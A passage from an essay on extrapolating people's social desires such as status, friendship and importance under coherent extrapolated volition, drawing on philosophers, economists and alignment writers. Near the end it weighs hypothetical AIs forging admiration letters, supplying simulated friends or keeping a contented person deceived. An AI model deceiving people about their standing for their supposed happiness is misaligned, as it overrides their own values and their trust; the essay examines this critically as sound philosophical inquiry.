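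Hanson recommends a compromise between the conflicting parts of a person, rather than outright victory for the unconscious mind. He complained that several people he met at a gathering all preferred "vigilant internal war". One way to compromise is to adopt ideals that openly serve ordinary ends. For example, Hanson might say that he wants respect for being an economist who consistently recommends efficient deals. He could admit this without embarrassment, and he thinks such deals would also do more good by utilitarian standards. Similarly, Ada could admit that she wants credit and look for work in which credit depends on the number of lives saved.

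This is attractive as advice, since Ada would no longer have to deceive herself. But a compromise requires two parties, and the unconscious mind may be unable to make or keep an agreement. Firefighters let some land burn to prevent larger fires, not because they think they owe the fire any land. The conscious mind might give in to a desire for status for a similar reason, because resisting it completely would backfire.

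Prudence and compromise would often lead to the same choices, but not always. Suppose a harmless drug could remove Ada's desire for recognition. If she had been indulging the desire only to keep it from causing trouble, she would have no reason to refuse the drug. If the desire has a claim of its own, removing it would end the conflict without giving that claim any weight. To defend his proposal, Hanson needs a reason to think the desire has such a claim. He says that people would do well to end their internal conflicts, but a critic can ask by whose standard, since a truce mainly helps the side that was losing.

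pjeby, who later criticised the two-part model, rejected the idea of two sides altogether. On this view people have a single set of preferences, and behaviour that someone disowns always gets them something they want or once wanted. They should find out what that is and look for a better way to get it. This is sensible advice for a man who interrupts people because he wants them to like him. But "always" is too strong. One participant in the discussion described having to touch a red dish on the way out of the back door because of a nagging fear that their mother would otherwise die. They knew that touching it made no difference, and both the compulsion and the attempt to satisfy it were uncomfortable.

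### Wanting to want

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt offered a different way to tell which desires are a person's own. *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) compares two addicts who both crave a drug. One hates his addiction and wants his desire to abstain to prevail. The other is happy to be addicted and would try to renew the craving if it faded. Frankfurt calls a desire about one's own desires a second-order desire. The unwilling addict makes his desire to abstain more truly his own by siding with it, and the craving becomes something like an outside force.

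This is close to the rule in CEV, under which the AI asks whether Fred wants a desire included in his volition. It has the advantage of leaving the decision to the person, and it treats social desires case by case. Someone might endorse wanting friends, disown wanting to humiliate a rival, and have mixed feelings about wanting to be famous.

It is unclear why a second-order desire should overrule the desire it is about. In *On the limits of idealized values* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines Harriet, who sadistically wants a co-worker to suffer and wishes she didn't. He points out that both are just desires. Most of us would side with her wish, but that may be because we dislike sadism. If Harriet were instead a kind woman who wished she were more ruthless, few people would be as sure that the wish reflected her true self.

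Frankfurt's defenders can reply that a second-order desire is not just another desire, because in forming it a person decides which of her desires to accept as her own. This describes something important, but if Byrnes is right, the wish for approval influences that decision. Ada may disown her wish for recognition only because her colleagues look down on people who want it.

Some evidence suggests that distance also makes people more idealistic. In experiments quoted in *Far Idealism Is Hypocritical*, people giving advice weighed ideals more heavily, and practical considerations less, than people choosing for themselves. Advisers gave more practical advice when researchers got them to think more concretely. Ada might therefore disown her desire for recognition when asked about it in general terms, but endorse it after a year in which nobody thanked her. The experiments don't show which answer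 is better, since she could be too high-minded when she thinks abstractly or too sorry for herself when she thinks concretely.

Some social pressure makes people wiser, so it is hard to correct for pressure by asking what people would endorse without it. A child left alone with a bag of sweets would endorse eating them all, and a parent who stops him may bring him closer to what he will want as an adult. Nobody grows up without any pressure, so the test would also require deciding which influences to remove, and that decision already involves a view about which desires are good.

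People can also stop endorsing a stated value when they learn where it came from. Another of Carlsmith's characters, Betty, feels passionate about a cause, but she would reject that passion if she knew it came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice and fit in with her peers. Alexander's discovery about the beggar strengthened his stated value, but Betty would give hers up and might be left with only the desire to impress Beatrice. So asking people what they endorse does not reliably protect their ideals from their social desires.

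### Would the desire survive the facts?

Full-information theories rely less on approval. Richard Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tests a desire by what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Brandt calls a desire rational if it would survive this process. The process must work through information alone, so a therapist may not use praise, moral language or personal prestige to change the desire.

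Brandt thought that being deprived of something early in life could leave a person with an exaggerated desire for it. Suppose Leo's parents ignored him unless he was performing. As an adult he interrupts his colleagues, and he can't enjoy a dinner unless everyone is listening to him. In cognitive psychotherapy, he would picture what he knows whenever the craving came: that his friends stay when he is quiet, that his interruptions drive people away, and that he is no longer a child whose parents might forget him. If the craving faded, it would fail Brandt's test. Brandt's ban on praise is especially important here, because a therapist could also stop Leo from interrupting by making him eager for the therapist's approval, which would only redirect the craving.

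The test may weaken a desire without removing it. Leo would probably still want people to listen to him sometimes, and that more ordinary wish would be rational by Brandt's standard.

Thinking vividly about friendship would tend to strengthen an ordinary wish for it, because the facts include how pleasant friendship is, how much friends help one another and how bad it feels to lose them. The wish for respect is more mixed. A carpenter who wants other carpenters to respect her work would probably still want this after thinking about what their respect involves. But a desire to be famous among strangers might fade once she vividly pictured how little they would know about her and how soon they would forget her. These are guesses, since nobody has put the social desires through the full procedure.

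Under Brandt's standard, desires that seem unhealthy can also count as rational. Leo's craving would qualify if no amount of vivid thinking weakened it. The test measures how desires respond to information, and a desire may stay the same because it is important to someone or because early experience fixed it in place.

Peter Railton avoids a different problem by asking what a fully informed person would want for their actual self. In *Moral Realism* (1986), a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and wants a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids, even though the informed Lonnie isn't thirsty himself.

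This is why a wiser Ada who no longer needed recognition could still advise the actual Ada to seek it. The same goes for company. An all-knowing Ada might find her colleagues' conversation dull, but she would have to consider what life is like for someone with the actual Ada's limits.

### Can anyone be fully informed?

David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the adviser may be impossible. To compare the lives someone could lead, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But what some lives are like depends on not knowing about others. Someone who has lived in many modern cities can't experience an Amish life as a person who has known nothing else would. The adviser could forget each life before starting the next, but would then have to recover all the memories and compare them from a point of view that belongs to none of those lives.

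Ada's adviser would face this difficulty too. A quiet career might feel humiliating to someone who had been world-famous but peaceful to someone who never had. The adviser needs to know how obscurity feels both after fame and without ever having been famous, and the order of the experiences affects the comparison.

Sobel also worried that the adviser might see an ordinary life as we would see our own after a serious brain injury, and conclude that the person would be better off dead. Connie Rosati, in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995), questioned the adviser's authority more generally, arguing that taking in so much information would change someone's personality, and that a person needs a reason to care what the changed version thinks. Railton can answer that the adviser wants what is best for the actual person. But two well-meaning advisers may disagree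 about what is best if the information changed them in different ways.

Carlsmith imagines the adviser as a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, which wants to fill the world with intricate patterns of light that it can't explain to him. It tells him that creating happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake, and he has no obvious way to tell whether it has seen something precious or gone wrong.

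Milder examples raise the same doubt. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns this could see the novel as either brainwashing or a more compelling vision of life, but after reading it he would see it as the latter. A full-information procedure that includes the novel would make him selfish, while anyone who leaves it out has decided in advance that altruism should win.

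Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the procedure for idealising a person's values. One is to find the procedure that is best regardless of the person's attitudes, but facts alone don't determine how much weight to give sympathy or consistency. Another is to use the procedure the person now favours, but they may be undecided or mistaken about it. The last is to use the procedure their idealised self would favour, but this is circular, because identifying the idealised self already requires a procedure. It also isn't enough that the resulting self approves of the procedure, since a brainwashed person might approve of the brainwashing.

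These objections don't affect every use of extrapolation. Fred needs only one fact to choose the right box, and Lonnie needs only a little medical knowledge. Carlsmith notes that simple mistakes about means make idealisation look easier than it is, because the harder cases, such as Ada's choice between lives and recognition, involve a conflict between things a person already wants. He concludes that people must partly create their values by choosing, and can treat their idealised selves as advisers they need not obey. If so, an AI could not calculate the full answer for Ada, because part of it would not exist until she had chosen.

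### Does it matter where a desire came from?

A different approach is to reject desires that have a bad origin. Dale and Saad (2024) give an analogy in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. Evolutionary debunking arguments apply the same reasoning to values, on the premise that natural selection gave us certain values because they helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not the values were correct.

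But wanting company differs from holding a belief about baobabs. Whether the belief is true doesn't depend on the believer, whereas what is good for Ada plausibly depends at least partly on what she wants. Dale and Saad similarly observe that nobody tries to debunk etiquette, because people's attitudes settle what counts as good manners. An argument from evolution threatens the claim that friendship would be valuable even if nobody wanted it, but not the claim that friendship is valuable to people who want it.

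An evolutionary explanation doesn't make someone a hypocrite either. In Minds Almost Meeting's *Hidden Motives*, a podcast episode with the philosopher Agnes Callard, Hanson suggests that hypocrisy might be a gap between the motives people present and the evolutionary explanation of their behaviour. Callard doubts that this is hypocrisy, and her doubt seems justified. A man who comforts a friend because he is worried about her isn't lying, even if evolution favoured such worry because it won our ancestors allies.

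A more careful argument is that people overrate status and allies because these used to matter more. In a small tribe, someone who lost the group's respect might also have lost food, protection and any chance of a mate. Today, a person who falls out with one group can often find another. If people want respect as a means to safety, they instinctively overrate it, and an extrapolation should correct that error.

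But if people want respect for its own sake, its importance now depends on their present values. On this view, wanting friendship, community and respect is part of what makes us human. Some people might care less about these things once they saw them as contests for allies and rank that make little difference on a larger scale, but the same reasoning applies to good food. The sense of taste evolved as a rough chemical test for nutrients, and few people lose their appetite on hearing this, although one person who defended the argument said it did make food matter somewhat less. And on a large enough scale nothing makes a difference, not even a civilisation that spans galaxies, because the universe will eventually run down.

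Still, a desire isn't justified just because it's part of being human. Scope insensitivity is human too, and it means that people feel hardly more distress about a thousand deaths than about ten. One reason to correct this but keep some other human tendencies is that it conflicts with people's own beliefs, since most people think each of the thousand lives matters. Wanting friends doesn't conflict with anything most people believe, but wanting to be the most admired member of a small club sometimes does, for instance when the member knows the club is trivial and neglects his children for it.

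Arguments from origins also threaten compassion. Concern for children and friends has an obvious evolutionary explanation. Concern for strangers looks safer, and Dale and Saad cite Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, who argue that evolution undermines egoism but not universal benevolence. But according to the theory behind the status objection, people profess benevolence because it attracts allies. Anyone who rejects the desire for status because of its origin would then have to reject the desire to save strangers too, and Ada would lose both of her reasons for working on malaria.

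Accidental origins raise the same problem. In the comments on cousin_it's post *Two questions about CEV that worry me*, jimrandomh proposed rejecting any value that exists only through historical accident and habit, and that every other society would reject even after hearing it explained. cousin_it replied that this would rule out far too much, since it could eliminate every value without a direct link to reproduction. Another reader wondered whether what remained would be enough to count as a volition. A third noted that religious believers often know they would have worshipped a different god if they had grown up elsewhere, and worship their own no less strongly.

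cousin_it's reply isn't quite fair to the proposal, which rejects only values that other societies would also reject. Compassion would probably pass, because people in very different societies recognise it. But friendship and respect would pass at least as easily, while the ideals peculiar to one culture would be the first to go. As a way of protecting people's stated values from their social desires, this test would work backwards.

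### What if there is no true preference?

All of these rules assume that people have true preferences to find. Gerardo Infante, Guilhem Lecouteux and Robert Sugden challenge this assumption in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They criticise economists who blame inconsistent choices on errors and try to work out what people would choose if they made none. They argue that this method treats a human being as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives no reason to believe that such an agent exists.

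Their argument can be illustrated by a cafeteria customer who takes cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is. The customer may know all about both foods and reason correctly, but find cake more appealing when it is in front. If so, neither choice was a mistake, and correcting mistakes won't reveal whether the customer really prefers cake or fruit.

Ada could be like this customer if a week on a malaria ward changed her choice without correcting any mistake. The University of Pennsylvania's *Hypocrisy*, a summary of a talk on evolution and inconsistency, supports this picture by describing the brain as a set of specialised systems, some of which work against each other. It says it is misguided to look for a single agent behind a person's words and actions.

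Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024) go further in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*. They propose that people mostly decide what to do by completing learned patterns, somewhat as a language model continues a text. Approval, disapproval and repetition leave influences in memory, and the situation determines which influence guides behaviour. For example, someone might belong to both a group that forbids alcohol and a whisky club that admires smoky Scotch. The first group has no view about which Scotch is best, so the two influences can't be added up on a common scale. Instead, the person follows one in some settings and the other elsewhere.

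On this theory, people may not have reasons until someone asks for them. Leibo and colleagues describe a Jain ritual in which worshippers place a flower on an idol. When asked why, some said they wanted to become pure like the flower, some said the scent made worship more pleasant, and others said it was just what Jains do. Similarly, Ada may never have ranked lives against recognition before someone presented her with the two projects.

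This would defeat the status objection, as would XiXiDu's claim that people have no set of values they "really" want. But it would also be a problem for CEV. Leibo and colleagues object that CEV treats moral disagreement as the result of misunderstanding, too little time to think, or impulses that our best selves would reject. They think societies hold together through laws, customs and other ways of managing conflict, even though their members disagree deeply.

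The theory isn't established. Its defenders call it a useful model and don't claim that it describes how people really are. It also has to explain why some desires, such as the desire for company, recur in almost every setting. The model can accommodate such a desire because it allows for influences from the body, but the desire then looks much less like a habit that one group happened to encourage.

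Sugden would avoid the search for true preferences by giving people more opportunities to get whatever they turn out to want. An AI could follow this advice by telling Ada the facts about both projects and leaving the choice to her. This is a good approach when the person is there to choose, but it helps less when an AI must act for people it can't consult or decide which opportunities to create.

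Some answers can still be better than others without one true ranking. Carlsmith expects his possible idealised selves to disagree about a lot, but none of the plausible ones would spend his resources on eating bricks. Few plausible versions of Ada would want a life without friends, though they might never agree on whether seven points of recognition are worth forty lives.

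## What would happen if the desire for status were extrapolated?

If every plausible version of Ada kept some of her desire for recognition, and everyone else's extrapolated self did too, an AI acting for all of them couldn't satisfy that desire for everyone. It would also have to predict how people competing for status would change one another's values, and those changes may not be improvements.

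### Why can't everyone have high status?

The economist Fred Hirsch used the idea of positional goods in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) to explain why some desires remain unsatisfied however rich a society becomes. In his best-known illustration, one spectator in a crowd can see better by standing on tiptoe, but if everyone does, nobody sees better.

A person's rank depends entirely on how they compare with others. If each of 1,000 people wants to be in the top tenth, only 100 can succeed. An AI could double everyone's talent and wealth, but the other 900 would still fail because everyone would be in the same order as before. By contrast, an AI that found a cure for malaria could give it to all 1,000.

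After reading the memoirs of film celebrities, one critic of CEV built an argument on the difference between wanting things for what they are and wanting to be ahead of others. A collector who loves antique cars can enjoy them alone, while an owner of Fabergé eggs may enjoy them only when showing them to someone with a slightly worse collection. An AI would find it hard to give everyone the first kind of satisfaction, but giving everyone the second kind is impossible.

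The critic also rejected the reply that people want status only for what it brings, because some people who could use their status to get other things keep collecting more of it instead. If an AI is allowed to correct this desire because it causes conflict, its designers have to explain how it would tell a real terminal value from one it is free to change. The critic concluded that reconciling all human values is not much easier than reconciling all possible values.

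That conclusion is too strong, because hardly anyone cares only about rank. One reader pointed out that a middle-class person today probably has a much better life than a king of 4000 BC. The critic guessed that 75% of people would say they would rather have been the king, but called this a wild guess. People who lost every contest for status could still prefer to lose in a world without hunger or disease, depending on how much rank matters to them compared with everything else.

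### How much would people give up to be ahead?

In 1995 the economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked 257 students, staff and faculty at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between two worlds. In one, they would earn $50,000 a year while others earned $25,000. In the other, they would earn $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Harvard Magazine reported that 48% chose the first world, where they would be poorer but earn more than others.

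The answers depended on the good in question. According to Robin Hanson's summary in *Mea Culpa*, attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods, and vacation time was the least positional. Solnick and Hemenway's 2005 follow-up found that health and safety were among the least positional, and that age, gender and income had no significant effect.

In one version of the survey, a third of respondents chose to be ahead when given the incomes above, and almost half did when every amount was four times as large. This suggests that people may not stop caring about rank once they are rich, although the respondents were only imagining these incomes.

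A single choice shows which world someone prefers but not how strongly they care about rank. In *How much do we care about absolute versus relative income and consumption*, Alpizar and colleagues (2005) therefore asked repeated questions about each good, so that they could estimate the strength of the concern. A simple model shows why this matters. Suppose a person's satisfaction is their own income minus some fraction g of what others earn, with incomes in thousands of dollars:

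- If they earn 50 and others earn 25, their satisfaction is 50 − 25g.
- If they earn 100 and others earn 200, it is 100 − 200g.

Satisfaction is higher in the first world whenever g is above 2/7, or about 0.29. So a person can choose to be poorer but ahead even if they care much more about their own income than about other people's. Someone with a g of 0.4 would have a satisfaction of 40 in the first world and 20 in the second. But if everyone earned 100, their satisfaction would be 60, more than the 40 they get from earning 50 and being ahead. In this model, making everyone equally richer helps everyone unless g is 1 or more.

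People may also care less about rank than they say in surveys. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues, partly from new surveys, that people do not prefer a high relative income to a high real one, and that their choices show this. Migration seems to support the argument, since many people move to richer countries where they will rank lower. But some migrants regret the loss of rank, like a doctor who has to take a junior programming job. Studies of well-being in rich Western countries also find that people are less satisfied when those they compare themselves with earn more, though results from poorer countries are mixed.

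Some people may not need to be far ahead of others. The University of Vermont summed up a later survey of Solnick's with the phrase "just ahead of the Joneses". This wish is more modest than wanting to be at the top, but their neighbors may have it too, and they can't both be ahead of each other.

### What would people agree on if they knew they couldn't all win?

Extrapolated people would understand that two people cannot each rank above the other. If Ada wants to rank above her colleague Omar, and Omar wants to rank above her, their wishes conflict, so CEV would not act on either. But they might agree that contests should be fair and that nobody should become homeless because they lost one. An AI could act on those wishes without deciding who wins.

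People who now have high status might still expect to lose from such an agreement. One participant in the discussion of the celebrity argument thought that building the AI might require their cooperation. The proposed solution was to satisfy everyone's other desires as fully as possible but keep the existing ranking wherever people want rank itself. This might win support, but it would also make permanent the effects of whatever luck or injustice produced that ranking. It is hard to see why people near the bottom would agree to that on reflection.

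### Three people, one ladder or three

A more attractive remedy is to have many kinds of status. Suppose Ada, Omar and their colleague Priya care only about their scientific reputations. Each gets a satisfaction of 2 for ranking first, 1 for second and 0 for last. The total is 3 however they are ranked, and one person can move up only if another moves down.

Now suppose that Omar starts to care about chess and Priya about singing, and that each of the three is the best at the pursuit they care about. Somebody is still last in each pursuit, but Priya no longer minds being the worst scientist, just as Ada doesn't mind being the worst singer. All three can have a satisfaction of 2, for a total of 6.

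This holds only if they don't compare the ladders. If they all think science is more impressive than chess, and chess more impressive than singing, they are back on a single ladder with Ada at the top. The last column of the table shows what happens if each person gives equal weight to this shared ranking and their own ladder.

| | One ladder | Three ladders, no comparison | Three ladders, half the weight on a shared ranking |
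|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Omar | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Priya | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 6 | 4.5 |

Even then, Priya is better off than she was with only one status ranking. The benefit disappears only if the shared ranking is all they care about.

People seem to compare status ladders with one another. A sceptic in the same discussion thought that the world's best player of a video game would happily swap places with the hundredth-best tennis player. The sceptic had dominated German competitions at school, but then began to mind that others did better in the orchestra and in mathematics contests. But people often disagree about which ladders matter. The owner of a second-rate collection of Fabergé eggs may decide that roses matter more, and pity the owner of better eggs for wasting so much money.

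An AI could also usefully encourage only a limited number of status hierarchies. Status consists of other people's respect, so Omar gains little from being the best at chess if nobody around him values chess. Yudkowsky similarly argues in *Dunbar's Function* (2008) that being the best at Go means something if many people know and play it, whereas being the best at playing tennis with a football is easier but seems artificial.

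### Would smaller communities help?

*Dunbar's Function* argues that human minds evolved for communities much smaller than the modern world. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar compared brain size with group size in 36 genera of primates and estimated that human groups would have about 150 members. Yudkowsky doubts the exact figure and thinks that a typical band of hunter-gatherers had 30 to 50. People now hear constantly about a few extraordinarily rich or attractive strangers, and react as if these strangers made up a large part of their neighbourhood. In a small band, it would be easier to be the best at something important.

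Smaller communities would greatly help people who want to be the best at something. Only one person can be the best singer in a community of eight billion, but if those people lived in separate communities of 50, 160 million of them could each be the best singer in their community. Smaller communities wouldn't help people who want to be in the top tenth, because only five people in a community of 50 can be, which is still one in ten.

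But the communities would have to stay separate in people's minds. A village's best singer may feel less special after hearing a recording of someone better, and keeping recordings out of the village would take away music that the villagers enjoy. In the long term, Yudkowsky hopes instead that people will become able to keep track of more relationships and specialise naturally in more subjects, until everyone could belong to a single community without being lost in it. This would change people as well as their surroundings, and he thinks deep changes to human emotions should come slowly.

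### Can people have respect without rank?

An AI could also try to give people respect that does not require anyone else to have lower status. Everyone in a village can listen to their neighbours, thank them and take their opinions seriously. Some people feel respectable and proud without being superior to anyone. Others seem obsessed with rank but may really be afraid that nobody will love them unless they are important. Extrapolation could help these people by showing them that they were mistaken about what they needed.

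Extrapolating the desire for status would not help everyone. Participants in the experiment on superiority felt better when they alone had high status than when everyone did, so equal respect apparently did not give them everything they wanted. Hanson suggests in *We Moderns Are Status-Mad* that people judge their rank partly by their absolute wealth, so everyone in a rich society could mistakenly feel high in status at once.

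The economist John Harsanyi offered a reason to disregard some desires for rank. In *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977), he argued that a calculation of the common good should leave out antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He reasoned that concern for others is why we count anyone's preferences, and that it can't also be a reason to help one person hurt another.

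Excluding malicious desires would rule out some desires for status but not all of them. Suppose Omar could press a button that ruined Ada's results without improving his own. If he would press it to come first, his desire is hostile and Harsanyi would exclude it. If he would refuse, but still work late to do better research than hers, he wants to excel and her lower rank is a consequence. Excluding malice would stop the sabotage, but one of them would still come second.

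People can care about rank without being envious. In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, the economist Robert Frank argues that competition for position can do large, tangible harm to people who can't easily avoid it. For example, if most parents pay for tutors, a child without one may lose a university place, so a parent may want to keep up without resenting anyone. Frank recommends a policy modelled on pollution charges, which would make wasteful competition more expensive without forbidding it. An AI could similarly discourage the most harmful contests without trying to remove the desire to win.

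### Are belonging and importance positional too?

Unlike the desire for status, the desire to belong can largely be satisfied without depriving anyone else. Four people, for example, can all be friends with one another, forming six friendships. The main constraint is time. By one of Dunbar's estimates, a group of 150 primates would have to spend 43% of its time on grooming, the way primates maintain their bonds. An AI could ease this constraint by giving people more free time, but that would not increase the number of top ranks.

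Belonging becomes positional when people want to be somebody's best friend or to belong to a group because it keeps others out. Even a group of three can be unstable because one person often feels left out. But that person usually wants to be included rather than to exclude somebody else, and the others can include them without giving up their own friendship.

Importance is harder to classify. A mother and father can both matter enormously to their child without either mattering less. But someone who wants to be needed may be frustrated by other people's abilities. The only doctor in a village is indispensable. If nine more arrive, the villagers are better off, but each doctor matters less to them. Importance in the sense of having a say is also limited, since a person has far more influence over a decision made by 50 people than over one made by 50 million. *Dunbar's Function* gives the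 example of employees in a large company who live under rules made by people they will never meet.

So an AI could try to satisfy everyone's desire for company, and much of their desire to matter, without favoring some people over others. But it couldn't satisfy everyone's desire to rank above others, because some people would have to rank below them.

### When virtue brings status

Competition can also change people's ideas of right and wrong. In Dai's account, some part of human values becomes the focus of a status contest, often by historical accident. People win admiration by showing more devotion to it than others do, and once most people have caught up, anyone who wants admiration has to go further. Being exceptionally virtuous is positional even when the virtue itself is not, so the standard can keep rising until it becomes absurd.

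Dai's example is filial piety in China, the duty to honour and care for one's parents. The ideal became more and more extreme, until people held someone up as a moral exemplar for cutting off a piece of their own flesh to make a medicinal broth for a sick parent. This is frightening because those involved would have felt that they were making moral progress rather than competing.

One example shows that this can happen but not how often. Moral improvement can also look extreme at first. Campaigners against slavery went further than most of their neighbours thought reasonable, and some won great admiration for it. An extrapolation that rejected every ideal spread by status would therefore lose good ideals as well as bad ones.

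It is difficult to decide whether an extreme ideal is part of someone's true values. In the comments on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, Dai suggests that many such ideals, including those of the Cultural Revolution, are largely products of status games and may be errors, but he would not want to rely on this. Another commenter points out that people who believed in hell wrote long private meditations on whether they deserved to go there. These are hard to explain as performance unless the writers expected somebody to read their diaries or imagined an audience.

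If the ideals are errors, CEV ought to correct them, but making us "more the people we wished we were" could reinforce them instead. Dai asks what would happen if people asked an aligned AI to make them more moral, and partly meant that they wanted fewer doubts about their present beliefs. For example, a devout son might wish that he never hesitated to sacrifice himself for his parents. An AI that modeled him without this hesitation would remove the feeling most likely to make him reconsider.

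A critic of Dai's account replies that the hesitation will still be there, even if nobody can see it. The critic compares a person who seems wholly devoted to an extreme ideal to a dictatorship that makes people attend parades and then cites their cheering as proof of unity. On this view, a person consists of several parts with different wishes, and extremes arise when one part silences the others. If the parts cooperated and were less afraid, the son would notice that he didn't want to cut himself. Dai doubts that fear has much to do with it, because people often join in wholeheartedly. Both accounts fit a person who shows no sign of conflict, so the critic needs independent evidence that the conflict exists.

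Another reply is that values are largely genetic and hard to change, and that status contests mainly affect the values people pretend to have. A good extrapolation would then disregard those pretended values. This would protect people from extreme ideals, but only by discounting much of what they sincerely profess, including their more admirable ideals.

Even a few extremists could matter if an AI combined people's values carelessly. In another thought experiment from the comments on *Managing risks while trying to do good*, an AI scores every outcome for each person from 0, for the worst it can think of, to 1, for the best, and adds up the scores. Suppose that for one person in a thousand, a world run by a sacred text scores 1 and everything else scores 0. The other 999 would much rather have a compromise, which scores 1 for them, but the worst outcome is so horrible that even the sacred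 world scores 0.9995. The sacred world then wins by about 999.5 to 999. CEV does not simply add up scores, but it does favour strong, clear wishes, which a contest in devotion tends to produce.

### Would people who "had grown up farther together" escape this?

CEV models how people would influence one another, which could make contests for status worse. If the simulated people still want approval, they may try to outdo one another in whatever their community admires, and they would have far longer to do so than any real community has had. Hanson argues in *Dreamtime Social Games* that societies under threat give status for useful abilities, such as hunting in a famine or fighting in a war, but that secure societies drift towards contests over less clearly useful abilities. Simulated people growing up together in perfect safety would have little to stop this drift.

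But they would also know more, and could compare the customs of many societies and see how their own ideals had escalated. A child who learns that another culture admires a different sacrifice may begin to question both. The behavior a community rewards can also change. Dai argues in *Managing risks while trying to do good* that altruists who care about status tend to play down the risks of their projects, because admitting them would make the projects look less good. A reader replied that people in circles concerned with AI safety now gain status by worrying about risks. If so, the desire for status can encourage caution as well as recklessness.

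The phrase "grown up farther together" does not specify whether people would still compete for status. If the model let everyone see who said what, people would keep competing for admiration. Hiding the speakers' names would weaken that competition, but might also weaken the affection and trust that help people learn from one another. Someone would have to choose between these versions before the extrapolation began.

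### Can people deliberate without competing?

In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes a way to protect reflection from some kinds of competition. Two rivals, for example, could let AI systems earn money, defend them and compete on their behalf while they took their time to decide what they wanted. The results of the competition would then have less effect on their values. Christiano thinks this is more realistic than asking everyone to stop competing, but he expects it to be messy because persuading other people is part of both deliberation and competition.

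Leaving competition to AI systems while people deliberate works better for money and security than for status. An AI can manage Alice's investments while she thinks, but she will still care what Bob thinks of her when they talk. In his comments on the proposal, Dai raises the opposite worry. He argues that much of what people think and say comes from a need to show that they are intelligent or loyal, which wins them allies, partners and careers, so it is unclear what would motivate them to deliberate at all if AI systems took over the competition.

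Competition may also correct mistakes. Dai suggests that the standards of reasoning people now rely on came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered. Without such pressure, standards might drift like fashions in clothing, since people also use beliefs to signal who they are. Christiano agrees that competition is a useful check, but sees little evidence that most societies would get permanently worse without it.

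Christiano and Dai disagree about how much is at stake. Christiano guesses that poor deliberation would lose about 10% of the future's potential value through mistakes the wisest people alive could avoid, and another 10% through mistakes that are harder to avoid. Dai thinks the loss could easily exceed half. Neither has a way to measure it. Dai has since considered an interim morality under which people would keep their options open until they understood better what they ought to value. Dai thinks this morality isn't more widely accepted because most people are playing status games instead of reasoning carefully about what is right.

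Christiano's main worry about the easier mistakes is that people will make them permanent. He is inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI could make possible, such as an instruction never to let one's beliefs change. People could still compete to be the most devoted son or the purest believer, but such a restriction would prevent the winners from binding themselves, and perhaps their descendants, to an ideal they might later regret.

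## Would a substitute for status or company satisfy the value?

An AI couldn't give everyone high status, but it might be able to convince everyone that they had it. It could also provide simulated friends, or remove people's desire for respect. If a person's true value is a need, and their stated values are only ways of meeting it, anything else that meets the need should be just as good. Yet few people would be happy to learn that an AI planned to treat them this way, which suggests they want more than to have a need met.

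### Feeling important and being important

Suppose an AI gives up on winning recognition for Ada's malaria research and considers three substitutes. It could forge letters from admirers, so that she falsely believes her field reveres her. It could give her simulated friends who ask for her advice and seem to rely on it. Or it could give her a drug that removes her need to matter to anyone. Whether any of these substitutes would work depends on what she wants.

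| | To feel important | To be important to others | To save lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged admiration | Satisfied until she finds out | Not satisfied | Not satisfied |
| Simulated friends | Satisfied if they seem to need her | Not satisfied, unless the friends are conscious | Not satisfied |
| Need removed | Gone, not satisfied | Gone, not satisfied | Not satisfied, but may remain |

Someone can feel important without being important, like a retired colonel whose nurses pretend to carry out his orders. Someone can also be important without feeling it, like a scientist who may never know that her forgotten discovery protects millions of people. The forged letters put Ada in the colonel's position. The simulated friends do too if they have no experiences, because then there is nobody for her to matter to.

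The drug is a different kind of substitute because it removes the desire without satisfying it. A man who takes a pill that stops him wanting to climb Everest is no longer frustrated, but he hasn't got what he wanted. If Ada kept working on malaria after taking the drug, her concern for patients was not just a substitute for mattering to people.

Someone making the status objection could say that Ada's deep motive is for real admiration, and that forged letters only seem to satisfy it, as a sweetener only seems to satisfy a taste for sugar. That is plausible, but it gives up the idea that anything producing the right feeling would satisfy the motive. Ada's desire for admiration would then be about other people, just as her desire to save lives is.

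### An illusion of high status

One critic argued from celebrity memoirs that an AI could not put everyone ahead of everyone else. A reader replied that the problem was easy to fix, because people could have the feelings they get from bossing others around, such as pride, without outranking anyone. The critic answered that the reader was telling these people to have different values rather than dealing with the ones they actually had. Another reader distinguished giving people what they value from giving them the feeling that they have it. This reader did not want a machine to give everyone the illusion of high status, but was glad to see people persuade one another to enjoy pursuits in which everyone can gain.

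Someone can be proud of their work without a false belief about their rank, so the first reader wasn't proposing a deception. The critic is right about people who would still want to come first after learning they could be proud without coming first. An AI that gave them only the pride would be changing what they want.

An AI that aimed at happiness would have less reason to avoid illusions. Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* (2005) recommended that AI systems learn to recognise human happiness and do what produces it in the long term. Yudkowsky had mocked such proposals by imagining a machine that covers the universe with smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would hardly be worse than ordinary people at telling a human being from a doll. This answers the smiley-face objection well but doesn't help with the colonel, because a machine could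 correctly recognise that he is a happy human being and keep deceiving him for that reason.

### The experience machine

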